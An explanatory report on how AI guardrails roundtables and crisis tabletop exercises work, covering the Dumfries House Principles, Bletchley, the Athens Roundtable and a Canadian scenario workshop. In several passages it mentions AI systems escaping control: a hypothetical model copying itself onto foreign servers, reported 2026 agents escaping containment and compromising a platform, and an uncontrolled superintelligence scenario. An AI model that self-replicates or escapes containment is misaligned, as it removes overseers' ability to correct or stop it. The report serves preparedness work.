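# AI guardrails roundtables and scenario exercises: how they work and whether they prepare institutions for AI risk

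## What AI guardrails roundtables and scenario exercises are

AI guardrails roundtables and scenario exercises are meetings at which officials, company staff and outside experts discuss limits on artificial intelligence or work through an imagined AI crisis. Governments, research institutes and civil society groups organise them, usually in private and for a day or less. Some produce a list of principles, and others produce a report on what went wrong in the simulation. The organisers hope that the people who attend, and the ministries and companies they return to, will handle a real event better after discussing one, but it is not obvious that they will.

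"AI guardrails roundtable" is a loose name for a family of events, and "guardrails" has two meanings. Engineers use it for software. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, who work for an AI governance company, describe guardrails as filters around a model that stop certain outputs, such as a list of blocked words, a detector for threats or hate speech, or a restriction on what users may ask. In policy, guardrails are rules, safeguards and institutional limits on how people develop and use AI. For example, Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) includes under government guardrails a voluntary American framework that can give federal officials up to 30 days of early access to new models. The two senses sometimes overlap, since a law could require a company to install filters. The rest of this report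 uses the policy sense, because officials at a roundtable mostly ask who may release a system, what tests it must pass first and who could stop it.

### Roundtables, workshops and exercises

A roundtable is a moderated discussion among invited participants, with no simulated events, though the term is used loosely. The Athens Roundtable of December 2025, held in London, brought together 140 people and opened with a reception at the House of Lords, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) draws on closed-door sessions at the same event, in which selected groups of experts talked for several hours, partly about what institutions would need to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents. Staff transcribed the discussions, removed the names and analysed the transcripts.

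Other hosts do it differently. Brookings, a Washington research institute, sent participants a briefing paper before a July 2026 dialogue and published it as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government published a summary from the chair of each discussion in *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). In December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles from confidential talks among technology companies, government and academia, as the Associated Press reported in *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

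In a scenario workshop, participants consider several imagined futures, such as one in which a few companies control the best models and one in which anybody can download them, and ask what each would mean for their institution. They don't have to make decisions under time pressure.

In a tabletop exercise, participants sit in a room, often in assigned roles, and say how they would respond to a fictional event as it unfolds. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic device, called an inject. It is a scripted message, such as an e-mail or a news article, that facilitators give participants to move the story on and force a response. New information, deliberation and a decision make up one turn. Adjudication means working out what follows from the decision, either by fixed rules or by the facilitators' judgement. Afterwards,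 participants hold a debrief, a structured discussion of what happened and what should change. Ideally, an after-action report then records the findings and recommended changes.

Emergency managers have a longer list of formats. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lists seven in its guide to running exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). Four are based on discussion and three on real-time operations.

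| Type | What participants do | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations, with little interaction | Learn existing plans, powers and ideas |
| Workshop | Work in groups on a product | Draft a plan, policy or agreement |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their response to a scenario | Find gaps in plans and clarify roles |
| Game | Make moves under rules, often in teams | Explore the consequences of decisions |
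| Drill | Carry out one operation | Check one function against a standard |
| Functional exercise | Run a command centre in real time, usually with simulated movement of people and equipment | Test coordination and procedures under pressure |
| Full-scale exercise | Move real people and equipment, often across several agencies | Test the whole response |

FEMA's "workshop" is a drafting session, closer to a working roundtable than to a scenario workshop. There is also little distinction between tabletop exercises and games in AI work. *Infinite Potential*, a report by the American research organisation RAND on seven two-hour sessions between June 2025 and April 2026, calls the sessions both games and exercises.

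The difference between discussion-based and operations-based exercises matters more. In a tabletop exercise, an official can say "we would call the cloud company" and the exercise moves on. In a functional exercise, she has to place the call, and may learn that the number is out of date or that the person who answers has no authority to act. FEMA recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises that build on one another, so that agencies discuss a plan before they try it under pressure. A single tabletop session can reveal a flaw in a plan, but finding no flaws is weak evidence that the plan would work.

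### The Chatham House Rule

Many of these meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that devised it. *Chatham House Rule*, a guide for events at the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), dates the Rule's adoption to 1927. Participants may use whatever they hear, but they may not reveal who said it, the speaker's organisation, or who else took part. According to Chatham House, any group can adopt the Rule for all or part of a meeting, and hosts who want stricter terms can hold the meeting off the record.

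The Rule allows people to report what was said without identifying who said it, though it is often mistaken for a promise of secrecy. A BetaKit reporter attended a gathering held under the Rule at the British High Commission in Ottawa. *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, the resulting article, reported that some of those present doubted whether the United States was acting in good faith on AI safety. Under the Rule, officials can voice doubts that they would never express on the record.

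A meeting is harder to judge afterwards when its report does not say who attended or who said what. If the report states that participants favoured a legal duty to disclose incidents, a reader cannot tell whether the idea came from the ministry that would have to draft the law, a company that would have to obey it, or a campaigner with no say in either. The reader also cannot check whether the officials who would run a real response were there.

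### Four questions about readiness

Institutional readiness here means knowing who would detect an AI event, who would lead the response, whom to consult and what powers the institution could use.

Suppose that an unauthorized copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, is running on servers rented from a cloud company abroad. It is not yet clear whether a thief, an employee or the model itself, acting on its own, made the copy.

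The developer would probably detect it, when its security staff notice a large transfer of data, or else the cloud company would, if a new customer's use of AI chips looks odd. The government finds out when one of them calls, so somebody there has to know whom to call. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with such events. In one of its scenarios, worried employees of an AI company would make good whistleblowers but don't know whom to contact. The paper's proposed remedies include regular government interviews with developers' staff, inspectors inside the companies and a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency.

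Deciding who leads is harder, because several agencies have a fair claim. The police would see a theft, and the intelligence services would see possible espionage. The cybersecurity agency would worry about what the copy might attack, and a government AI institute, if there is one, may be the only body that has tested the model. Unless someone has chosen a lead agency beforehand, officials spend the first hours choosing one. Wasil and colleagues recommended a dedicated emergency unit and a clearer division of responsibilities among agencies.

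The first party to consult is the developer, who knows what the model can do and whether the copy still has its safeguards. Others include the cloud company, the government of the country where the servers are, and the operators of anything the copy might disrupt. Local authorities are easy to forget, but players in the RAND games, whose scenario combined foreign influence operations with attacks on AI infrastructure, concluded that state and local officials might encounter the problem first, without clear lines of communication to federal agencies.

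The quickest way to shut down the copy may require no government powers, because the cloud company can close the account under its own terms of service if someone persuades it to. Otherwise, officials would need a court order at home and the cooperation of a foreign government, both of which take time. The voluntary American framework would help only in that officials might already have examined the model; early access before release gives them no control over a copy on a foreign server. If whoever made the copy has also posted it for download, switching off the servers will not undo the release. Wasil and colleagues therefore wanted both better protection for model weights, the trained parameters that make up the copy, and triggers agreed in advance for activating an emergency plan. These triggers, or escalation thresholds, are hard to choose. Participants in the European sessions behind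 RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* repeatedly asked when a run of AI-enabled attacks stops being routine and becomes a national crisis.

A government with good answers to all four questions could still respond badly, for example because it lacked staff or its ministers hesitated. Readiness in this sense is a minimum, but an outsider can check it by asking for the contact list, the name of the lead agency and the legal basis for its powers.

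### From war games to AI exercises

The methods are much older than AI. In the 1820s the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a war game in which officers wrote orders over a map and an umpire used dice and tables to work out the results. The umpire showed each side only what a commander in the field could have known. Later in the century, some Prussian officers found the tables too slow and let an experienced umpire decide the results instead. Designers of AI exercises must also choose between fixed rules and expert judgement.

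RAND adapted war games to politics in the 1950s. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier developed games there in which teams played governments and referees ruled on which moves were plausible. Another role, "Nature", supplied events that no government controlled, such as a famine or a leader's death, and was a forerunner of the inject. Around 1970, Pierre Wack and fellow planners at the oil company Shell took a different approach. They wrote contrasting accounts of the future, including one in which oil-producing countries forced up the price, to unsettle managers who expected steady growth. When the price shock came in 1973, Shell had already considered the possibility. Scenario workshops descend more from Shell's work than from war games.

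Public health and cybersecurity then made exercises part of ordinary preparedness. In the 2001 exercise Dark Winter, former senior American officials played a national security council facing a smallpox attack. Event 201 simulated a coronavirus pandemic in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. Two large cyber exercises, NATO's Locked Shields and the European Union's Cyber Europe, have run since 2010. They combine tabletop discussion with hands-on technical defence, as Vykopal and colleagues explain. Exercises about advanced AI followed from about 2018, when researchers in Britain began to develop the role-play game that became Intelligence Rising. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes the US government's first AI exercise, a four-hour simulation of a security incident held in June 2024.

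### Why interest grew in 2026

For most of that history, organisers had to invent their AI emergencies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their contained environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its development work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In October, Anthropic warned that AI systems might within months be able to copy themselves across the internet without anyone being able to stop them, the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24 reported in *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*. After that, a scenario about a model copied onto rented servers no longer seemed far-fetched.

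That same month, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. In the article, which Ya Libnan reposted as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and added that the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

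Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* goes further than Axios's report by presenting the companies as running scenarios of a runaway AI. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* is closer to the original, in which the companies are planning mainly for public anger and political reaction, and above all for educating members of Congress who will be under pressure to legislate. Such planning would not necessarily help a company find a stolen model. OpenAI did not say in its statement what its exercises test or whether anything changed as a result, so it is unclear which kind of preparation they provide.

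Some people also doubt the forecasts. In Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched". But the case for rehearsing doesn't depend on the worst forecast being right, because the four readiness questions apply equally to an ordinary theft.

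### What has to be true for an exercise to work

The argument for holding these events is that participants learn something and agree on what to do about it, their institutions then change their plans, and the response to a real event improves as a result.

In the copied-model example, a senior official learns during the exercise that her ministry has no contact at the large cloud companies. The participants agree that the cybersecurity agency should lead in such cases. Over the following months, the government writes that into its emergency plan and gives the agency a budget and the legal power to act. When a model is later copied for real, the agency gets the servers running it shut down in hours instead of days.

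Any step in this chain can fail. The official may learn something false because the scenario was unrealistic or a facilitator steered the discussion. The people who reach the agreement may have no authority to carry it out. A sound recommendation may go unused because nobody reopens the after-action report, and a revised plan may fail for reasons the exercise did not cover. An exercise can also help without changing any plan, since two officials who met there and kept each other's numbers may respond faster.

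The later claims are also harder to check. A questionnaire at the end of the day can give some idea of what participants learned, though even that is less common than one might expect. Vykopal and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on tabletop exercises in computing and found that six discussed how to evaluate the exercise, none with a specific research method. To show that a plan changed, someone has to compare documents months later. Showing that the response improved requires a real incident, or at least a demanding functional exercise, and an estimate of how the same institution would have coped without the rehearsal.

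## How roundtable discussions produce shared principles

A roundtable that aims to produce shared principles must turn its discussion into a page or two that people with opposed interests will accept. The Dumfries House Principles are a prominent recent example. On 17 September 2026, King Charles III hosted AI executives, officials and others at Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could champion a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation then ran confidential talks on the wording and published ten principles on 4 December, including "AI must serve human beings and the environment" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable".

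### From the guest list to the published text

Organisers first choose participants whose agreement would matter, and those people need a reason to come. At Dumfries House, the host was part of the reason. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that an invitation to Buckingham Palace, where the launch took place, has "a certain sort of cachet". The King invited about 30 AI leaders to the first meeting, according to a Politico report cited in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026).

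Guests also differ in what they can promise, since a chief executive can hold back a product but a policy leader usually has to get approval first. Nvidia sent its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to the September meeting, and OpenAI sent its chief financial officer. Anthropic sent its head of global affairs and then, for the launch, a regional policy leader, according to The National.

Many organisers then circulate a background paper, as Brookings did before its July 2026 dialogue, so that they don't have to use the first hour to explain what a frontier model is. The paper also sets the agenda. St George's House's *AI* (2024) reports on a two-day consultation in October 2023, with four working groups on misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities, and lawmaking and regulation. The framework for discussion deliberately omitted existential risk and bias, though the report acknowledges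 that bias was relevant to the topics discussed. Omitting existential risk made the consultation unlikely to produce a principle about losing control of AI, whatever the participants thought.

Next, the host sets the confidentiality terms. Hosts often use the Chatham House Rule, but they can be stricter. Buckingham Palace kept the date of the Dumfries House meeting secret until the last moment and did not publish the full guest list, according to Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026).

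The discussion usually opens with a broad question. ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) describes the King asking his guests to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI development. The plan was for him to leave the discussion to them. A broad opening lets participants raise concerns the organisers did not foresee and state a position before anyone attacks it.

The moderator then narrows the discussion to the points on which people actually disagree. In September 2026 the obvious disagreement was over whether to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just proposed that companies and countries plan a coordinated slowdown. Huang replied at Dumfries House that each company should hold back its own product when it is not safe enough. Days later he told the journalist Ezra Klein that if the labs can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down", according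 to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). So both men accepted that development should stop under some conditions. A good moderator would try to focus the group on what remained in dispute, which was who decides that a model is unsafe and whether one company's failure should stop the others.

Some groups vote to narrow their list of principles. At the 2017 Asilomar conference in California, which produced 23 principles for AI, the organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the attendees supported it. This high threshold strengthens the claim of consensus, but it also lets a small minority block any principle.

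Drafting comes next and often takes much longer than the meeting. A few people write a text, the participants suggest changes, and the writers look for wording that nobody will reject. Organisers can also test a draft against a simulated crisis and then revise it. At Dumfries House, about eleven weeks passed between the meeting and publication. The King said he had heard of robust debate and occasional disagreement during that time, but also of a remarkable willingness to listen, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026).

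Finally, someone has to decide whose names go on the document. The News Media Alliance's *Global Principles on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a set of demands about how AI developers use journalism and other published work, is written on behalf of "the undersigned publisher organisations", so readers know exactly who endorses it.

Press reports conflict on whether AI companies have signed the Dumfries House Principles. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes the principles as values that AI companies "have put their names to". According to Freedom Bunker, no company has formally signed, and royal sources regard the companies' work on the draft and attendance at the launch as voluntary support. The second account better fits the statement from the organiser, the Ditchley Foundation. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026)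 lists companies whose people contributed, including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but no signatories. The closest it comes to a company endorsement is a remark by George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments: "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles for AI".

Whether a company signed the principles or only took part in the discussion will matter if it later does something that a principle forbids. A company that signed would have broken its word, while one that only took part can answer that its staff attended a discussion and the charity wrote up the result.

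### Four cases compared

The Dumfries House process is one of several ways to run a roundtable. The table lists it with the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the 2025 Athens Roundtable, and six roundtables run by the non-profit AI Safety Asia that contributed to a 2025 Brookings report on Southeast Asia.

| Case | Participants | Confidentiality | Output | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
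| Bletchley roundtables, November 2023 | Governments, companies, academics and some civil society groups | Closed discussions, but a public list of attending governments and organisations | A summary by each chair; governments also issued a declaration | Political commitment by the governments; none from the summaries |
| AI Safety Asia roundtables, report in 2025 | People concerned with AI policy in Southeast Asia, over six meetings | Readers see the combined findings | A research report from Brookings | Advice only |
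| Athens Roundtable, December 2025 | About 140 people | Plenaries and closed expert sessions; staff removed names from the transcripts | Reports by The Future Society | Advice only |
| Dumfries House, September to December 2026 | About 30 invited AI leaders at the start, with some people from government and civil society | Confidential drafting; no full guest list for the first meeting | Ten principles from the Ditchley Foundation | Voluntary, with no signatories and no penalties |

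Only Bletchley produced a text that governments committed to. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it, but this did not make the language more precise. *The Bletchley Declaration by countries attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) states that a long list of matters, from human rights and transparency to bias and privacy, "needs to be addressed", and that passage doesn't specify who should address them. The countries at the summit took a more concrete step outside the declaration when they backed an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report has had later editions, so outsiders can check that somebody did the work.

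The Athens and AI Safety Asia roundtables contributed to reports, which do not need every participant's agreement. An author can include a good idea that two people raised in a closed session even if others objected, and can describe a disagreement instead of finding wording that avoids it. Reports can therefore be more specific than shared principles, but a minister or company can ignore a report without breaking a commitment.

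### What the principles ask, and of whom

One way to judge a principle is by whether it specifies who must do what, by when, and how anyone could check that they had done it. "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" specifies none of these. A company could claim to follow it by delaying a release for a week, stopping training altogether, or merely having a large safety team.

The principle "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design" is a little better, since design is the developer's job. But KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) objects that almost any product could meet this standard, because nobody has said how to test for it.

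The National quotes a clause that does name the responsible parties: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model that misses a tumour. The hospital will argue that the model was defective, and the developer will argue that the hospital used it for the wrong patients. Both can accept the principle and still disagree about who pays, because "proportionate" does not specify each party's share, and a court would need a liability law to decide it.

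The most demanding clause that reporters have described requires humans to keep making decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty, rather than approving a machine's decision as a formality. An auditor could test this by checking how long a judge or doctor spends on each case and how often they overrule the machine. However, most of the burden falls on armies, courts, hospitals and insurers, and the AI companies that helped draft the clause make few of these decisions.

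The principles also cover red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks against critical systems. These subjects are precise, and self-replication bears directly on the example of a copied model on rented servers. But the red lines are to come from an international agreement that governments have yet to negotiate. Under the principles, anyone who builds dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account, but it is unclear by whom.

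Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that each principle comes with "practical implications". One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. A patient can find out whether such an appeal exists, so this implication passes part of the test. The press accounts mention no deadline for setting one up, and KBY Technologies found no mechanism in them for checking whether a company complies.

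A principle that passed would look more like a regulation. For example, it might require a developer that learns somebody has copied its model to tell the national cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and require the agency to publish the number of such reports each year. That would also partly answer the readiness question of who detects an event and whom they call.

Bodies that do not need the companies' consent can more easily make specific proposals. On 14 September 2026, three days before the Dumfries House meeting, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published its own. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a new AI law and a single regulator with enforcement powers. The committee says existing regulators cannot test a system before release or prevent its release. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, explain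 that the proposed body could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, and that the government was due to reply by 14 November. They also warn that a single regulator for every sector could lack specialist knowledge, an objection they can make only because the proposal is specific. The committee can't force the government to accept the proposal, so it may still have no effect.

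### Why agreement comes at a general level

The dispute about slowing down shows how general wording lets a group agree on a principle without resolving its disagreement. Amodei could read "prudence at the frontier" as support for a coordinated slowdown, and Huang could read it as a description of what careful engineers already do. If the drafters had been more specific, one side would probably have rejected "a joint pause when a model fails an agreed test", and the other might have rejected "each company decides for itself".

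Representatives' limited authority also constrains what they can agree to. A representative can accept a broad statement on the spot, but a promise to delay products or share incident data needs approval from lawyers, engineers and perhaps the board. Rival companies have to be careful about agreeing in private on when to release products, because competition law may forbid it. Adding participants makes agreement harder, since each brings further objections and everyone has to accept the wording.

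Organisers may also want a general text. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation likewise says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. A reasonable argument for this is that AI changes fast. A rule tied to a particular kind of model or amount of computing power could be obsolete within a year or two, whereas a principle about human control would still apply. But a general principle only stays useful if someone keeps writing specific rules to go with it.

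### Trust, vocabulary and later rules

Defenders of general principles reply that a list can be worthwhile even if it doesn't direct anyone's conduct, because it can build trust, give people a common vocabulary, and serve as a basis for later rules. The evidence for these benefits varies considerably.

There is little evidence that the discussions build trust. The Ditchley Foundation hopes that the principles will build trust in AI, but they are too new for anyone to have measured an effect on the public. It is more plausible that the discussions build trust among participants. Before the Bletchley summit, the foundation held a discussion with Berkeley that included Chinese participants and leading AI researchers, and China later joined the Bletchley Declaration. This is consistent with the idea that low-profile talks make later agreements easier, though China might have joined anyway.

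Personal contacts could also help in a crisis. The guests at the December launch included Ollie Ilott, who heads the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. If a British company found a copy of its model on a foreign server, its executives might well want to call him. Such contacts don't last unless institutions maintain them, because the people involved change. Hassabis had given up running Google's AI work in August, and Anthropic sent different people to the two events. Contacts are more likely to survive these changes if an office keeps a list of them than if they depend on individuals knowing each other.

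There is better evidence that principles spread a shared vocabulary. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* sets several international lists of AI principles side by side. Transparency, accountability and some form of safety or robustness appear in both the European Commission's ethics guidelines and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. More than 47 countries adhere to the OECD principles. The European Union's AI Act uses a definition of an AI system that closely follows the OECD's, which helps governments and companies know they are discussing the same thing.

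People can agree on a word without agreeing on what it means. At the St George's House consultation, defining AI proved so troublesome that the report used another term, "artificial-intelligence technologies", for practical applications. Words like "prudence" and "fairness" won't help officials much during an emergency, when they need to agree on narrower terms, such as what counts as a loss of control or a serious incident.

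The best-supported claim is that principles can lead to rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to the European Commission's 2019 guidelines in its preamble, which imposes no duties, but several of the guidelines' headings, including human oversight, transparency and data governance, reappear in the body of the Act as legal requirements for high-risk systems. The OECD principles informed Scotland's AI strategy, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission notes. The Asilomar principles had less influence. The text of a California resolution on LegiScan recites all 23 of them, but a resolution of that kind expresses support and creates no new obligations.

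In these cases the principles led to something, and lists that no legislature took up are easy to overlook. The European case was also unusually favourable, because the Commission set up the expert group that wrote the guidelines and then proposed the law itself. The Ditchley Foundation has no power to propose laws. The British government plans to seek a global AI agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027, and its negotiators could borrow from the Dumfries House text, particularly the red lines. That would be the first real test of the principles as a basis for rules. However, the G20 effort is separate from the King's, and the government has not committed to using the text.

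### Who is missing or outweighed

The host's account, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), describes the September meeting as bringing together civil society, the technology sector and government. The guests reporters named were mostly executives, along with the British AI minister and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. Without a full list, an outsider cannot say how many campaigners, trade unionists or consumer groups were there, or whether any of them helped draft the principles. Two of the ten principles concern work and education, so it would be useful to know whether a union or a teachers' organisation had seen them.

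The Bletchley summit had the same problem. Before it began, more than 100 civil society organisations and individuals complained in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, that it marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. A handful of civil society groups did attend.

Attendance alone would not give such groups equal weight. The companies know things about their unreleased models that nobody else in the room knows, and they have staff who can produce a new draft overnight. Their threat to leave is also stronger, because the principles lose much of their point if a large AI developer withdraws, while a small charity's departure will hardly delay publication. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, approved of the principles but told the BBC that companies could no longer go on deciding alone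 what happens, according to Infobae. He added that governments were offering the companies tax breaks and data centres even as the companies warned of existential risks from their own products.

Countries without frontier developers have even less influence over such a text. The King asked his guests to build international cooperation that would leave no nation behind. Buckingham Palace confirmed that China was represented but gave no details, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026). The foundation that managed the drafting specialises in US-European relations, and the AI companies it named are American-owned.

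A ministry in Southeast Asia may have different priorities from a frontier developer. It may want to know whether anyone has tested a model in Thai or Indonesian, or whether the developer would tell the ministry about a dangerous flaw at the same time as the US government. Roundtables like AI Safety Asia's are valuable because people in the region can put such questions on the agenda themselves. But the companies that would have to change their behaviour are not obliged to respond to the resulting report. A more useful design might start with regional discussions and then hold a session at which the developers have to answer.

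No method of selecting participants will satisfy everyone. At a Ditchley Foundation conference (2020), participants compared their discussion to a constitutional convention and wondered who could serve as delegates with the public's consent. An invited group can avoid this problem if it only offers ideas, but once it publishes principles for the whole of society, people who were not invited have reason to ask who chose its members.

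### Candour and accountability

Organisers accept some of these drawbacks because they expect people to speak more frankly in private. An AI company's representative may admit privately that a safety test is unreliable, which she could not do in public without alarming investors and inviting lawsuits. Privacy also makes it easier to change one's mind. If Huang had softened his opposition to a coordinated slowdown during the drafting, he could have done so without news reports that he had backed down.

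It is hard to tell how candid the participants are, because the evidence is also confidential. The King based his remarks about debate and disagreement on what others had told him, and he didn't identify the disputed clauses, so outsiders can't tell whether "prudence at the frontier" was the original wording or a weakened commitment to pause. A company's customers and regulators have no way of finding out whether it weakened a clause. A parliamentary committee, by contrast, names its members and publishes its report, which probably makes its witnesses more guarded.

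Some intermediate arrangements reduce candour only slightly. The British government published the list of organisations that attended Bletchley and the chairs' summaries, without attributing particular remarks. The Future Society's staff worked from anonymised transcripts, so the findings did not depend on one rapporteur's memory. Organisers could also publish failed proposals anonymously or allow participants to attach a short dissent. When a group produces a list of principles, the rejected proposals may be the most informative part, since officials could see from them which questions the group could not settle and officials will have to settle before an emergency.

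## How the scenario is chosen

To test a principle or a plan, organisers can describe a possible world some years ahead, such as 2030 with one company in control of the best AI, or a crisis that starts today, such as the copied model running on rented servers.

### Future worlds and present crises

Scenarios set in future worlds suit decisions about treaties, data centres and training programmes, which take years to carry out. A ministry can use them to test whether its plans would still make sense if AI improved much faster than expected. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five such worlds for departments to test policies against. Britain's health department took the three with the most capable AI and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about what each would mean for patients and staff.

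The drawback of setting a scenario in a future world is that participants don't have to act. They can agree that 2030 will require international cooperation without knowing which foreign official they would call tonight, and they can assume that somebody will have set up the agency they need by then.

When the scenario is a crisis that starts today, participants can rely only on the laws, staff and contacts that already exist. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that officials can answer all four readiness questions just by imagining that a crisis happened today. But a crisis scenario tests only part of a government's AI policy. A government that handles a stolen model well may still have the wrong policy on jobs or military AI, and because the exercise starts after the theft, it is too late for participants to protect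 the model better.

An exercise can combine the two kinds. The Government Office for Science suggests adding a shock to one of its worlds, such as a policy failing, a trend stopping, or something unexpected happening. In one of its examples, the checks that government and leading AI companies agreed on don't work because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses.

### Thirty combinations in Ottawa

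A Canadian workshop shows how much depends on which scenarios are chosen. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Ontario, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule. The scenarios were adapted from a background paper that participants received beforehand. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, sets out the scenarios and summarises the discussion of each.

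The organisers built their scenarios from three variables. The first was how far AI capabilities would have advanced by 2030. They might stall, reach a plateau, keep improving fast, match human experts at most mental work, or far exceed them, a level the organisers called superintelligence. The second was whether people could reliably control the systems. The third was whether one, two, or many developers would be at the frontier.

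Five trajectories, two levels of control and three patterns of competition give 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. At 45 minutes each, the participants would have needed more than 22 hours to discuss them all, while five scenarios take under four hours. Working in parallel would not have helped much, since dividing 30 people among 30 scenarios leaves one person per group.

The table traces how the organisers' choices reduce 30 combinations to five.

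| Choice | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Start with the full grid | 30 |
| Treat a plateau and fast progress as one, since nobody on a plateau could be sure it would last | 24 |
| Skip human-level AI, on the assumption that superintelligence would follow almost at once | 18 |
| Leave out uncontrollable versions of the less capable systems | 12 |
| Treat uncontrollable superintelligence as one case, however many there are | 10 |
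| Treat many and two controllers of superintelligence as one case | 9 |
| Choose one pattern of competition for stalled AI and one for fast-improving AI | 5 |

In the first of the five scenarios, AI Stall, the technology barely improves but spreads through the economy. In Precarious Precipice, AI does many expert tasks and could suddenly leap ahead. In Hypercompetition, humans control two or more superintelligences, in Hyperpower they control one, and in Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) nobody is in control.

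Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain most of these cuts, though not the last two. They preferred extreme scenarios because these are harder and governments tend to neglect them. The most questionable cut is the removal of weaker systems that people can't control. They reasoned that less capable systems are probably easier to control, and that reliable ones will spread further and create more opportunities for misuse. Precarious Precipice mentions that agents might escape control, but only as one risk among many. The workshop had thus given little attention to the kind of event that occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped.

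Cass-Beggs and da Mota also list variables that the grid left out but that readers may want to consider, including how quickly businesses adopt AI, whether cyber attackers or defenders have the advantage, whether officials can keep up with the technology, and whether a war or pandemic is happening at the same time. Adding one of these, with two values, would double the grid to 60.

### What the participants said

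The organisers split Hypercompetition by whether companies or governments were in control, and Hyperpower by whether the controller was American or Chinese. This brought the number of discussions to seven.

The AI Stall group concluded that adoption alone could transform national security. It worried about security services too slow to adapt, and about dependence on a few AI systems whose failure would affect everyone. The Precarious Precipice group feared that people would forget how to do work they had handed over to machines. Some of its members expected higher productivity in the workplace, while others thought employers would respond by demanding more and cutting jobs.

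In the discussion of rival companies, some participants expected governments to nationalise superintelligence once they understood its importance. Others doubted that the executives kept "in the loop" would have the expertise or incentives to manage it. The group discussing rival states compared the situation to the Cold War and wanted channels for sharing information, so that neither side would misjudge the other's strength and attack.

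The two Hyperpower discussions differed. When the United States held the only superintelligence, some participants thought it might solve all problems, while others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will, which better ideas would not create. Participants also saw a serious danger of nuclear war, perhaps started by an adversary trying to stop American dominance before it was too late. When China held the only superintelligence, participants identified no benefits, and some called this the worst thing that could happen. When asked what would happen if American politics changed and the alliance with Canada weakened, some suggested hoping to stay on good terms with the United States.

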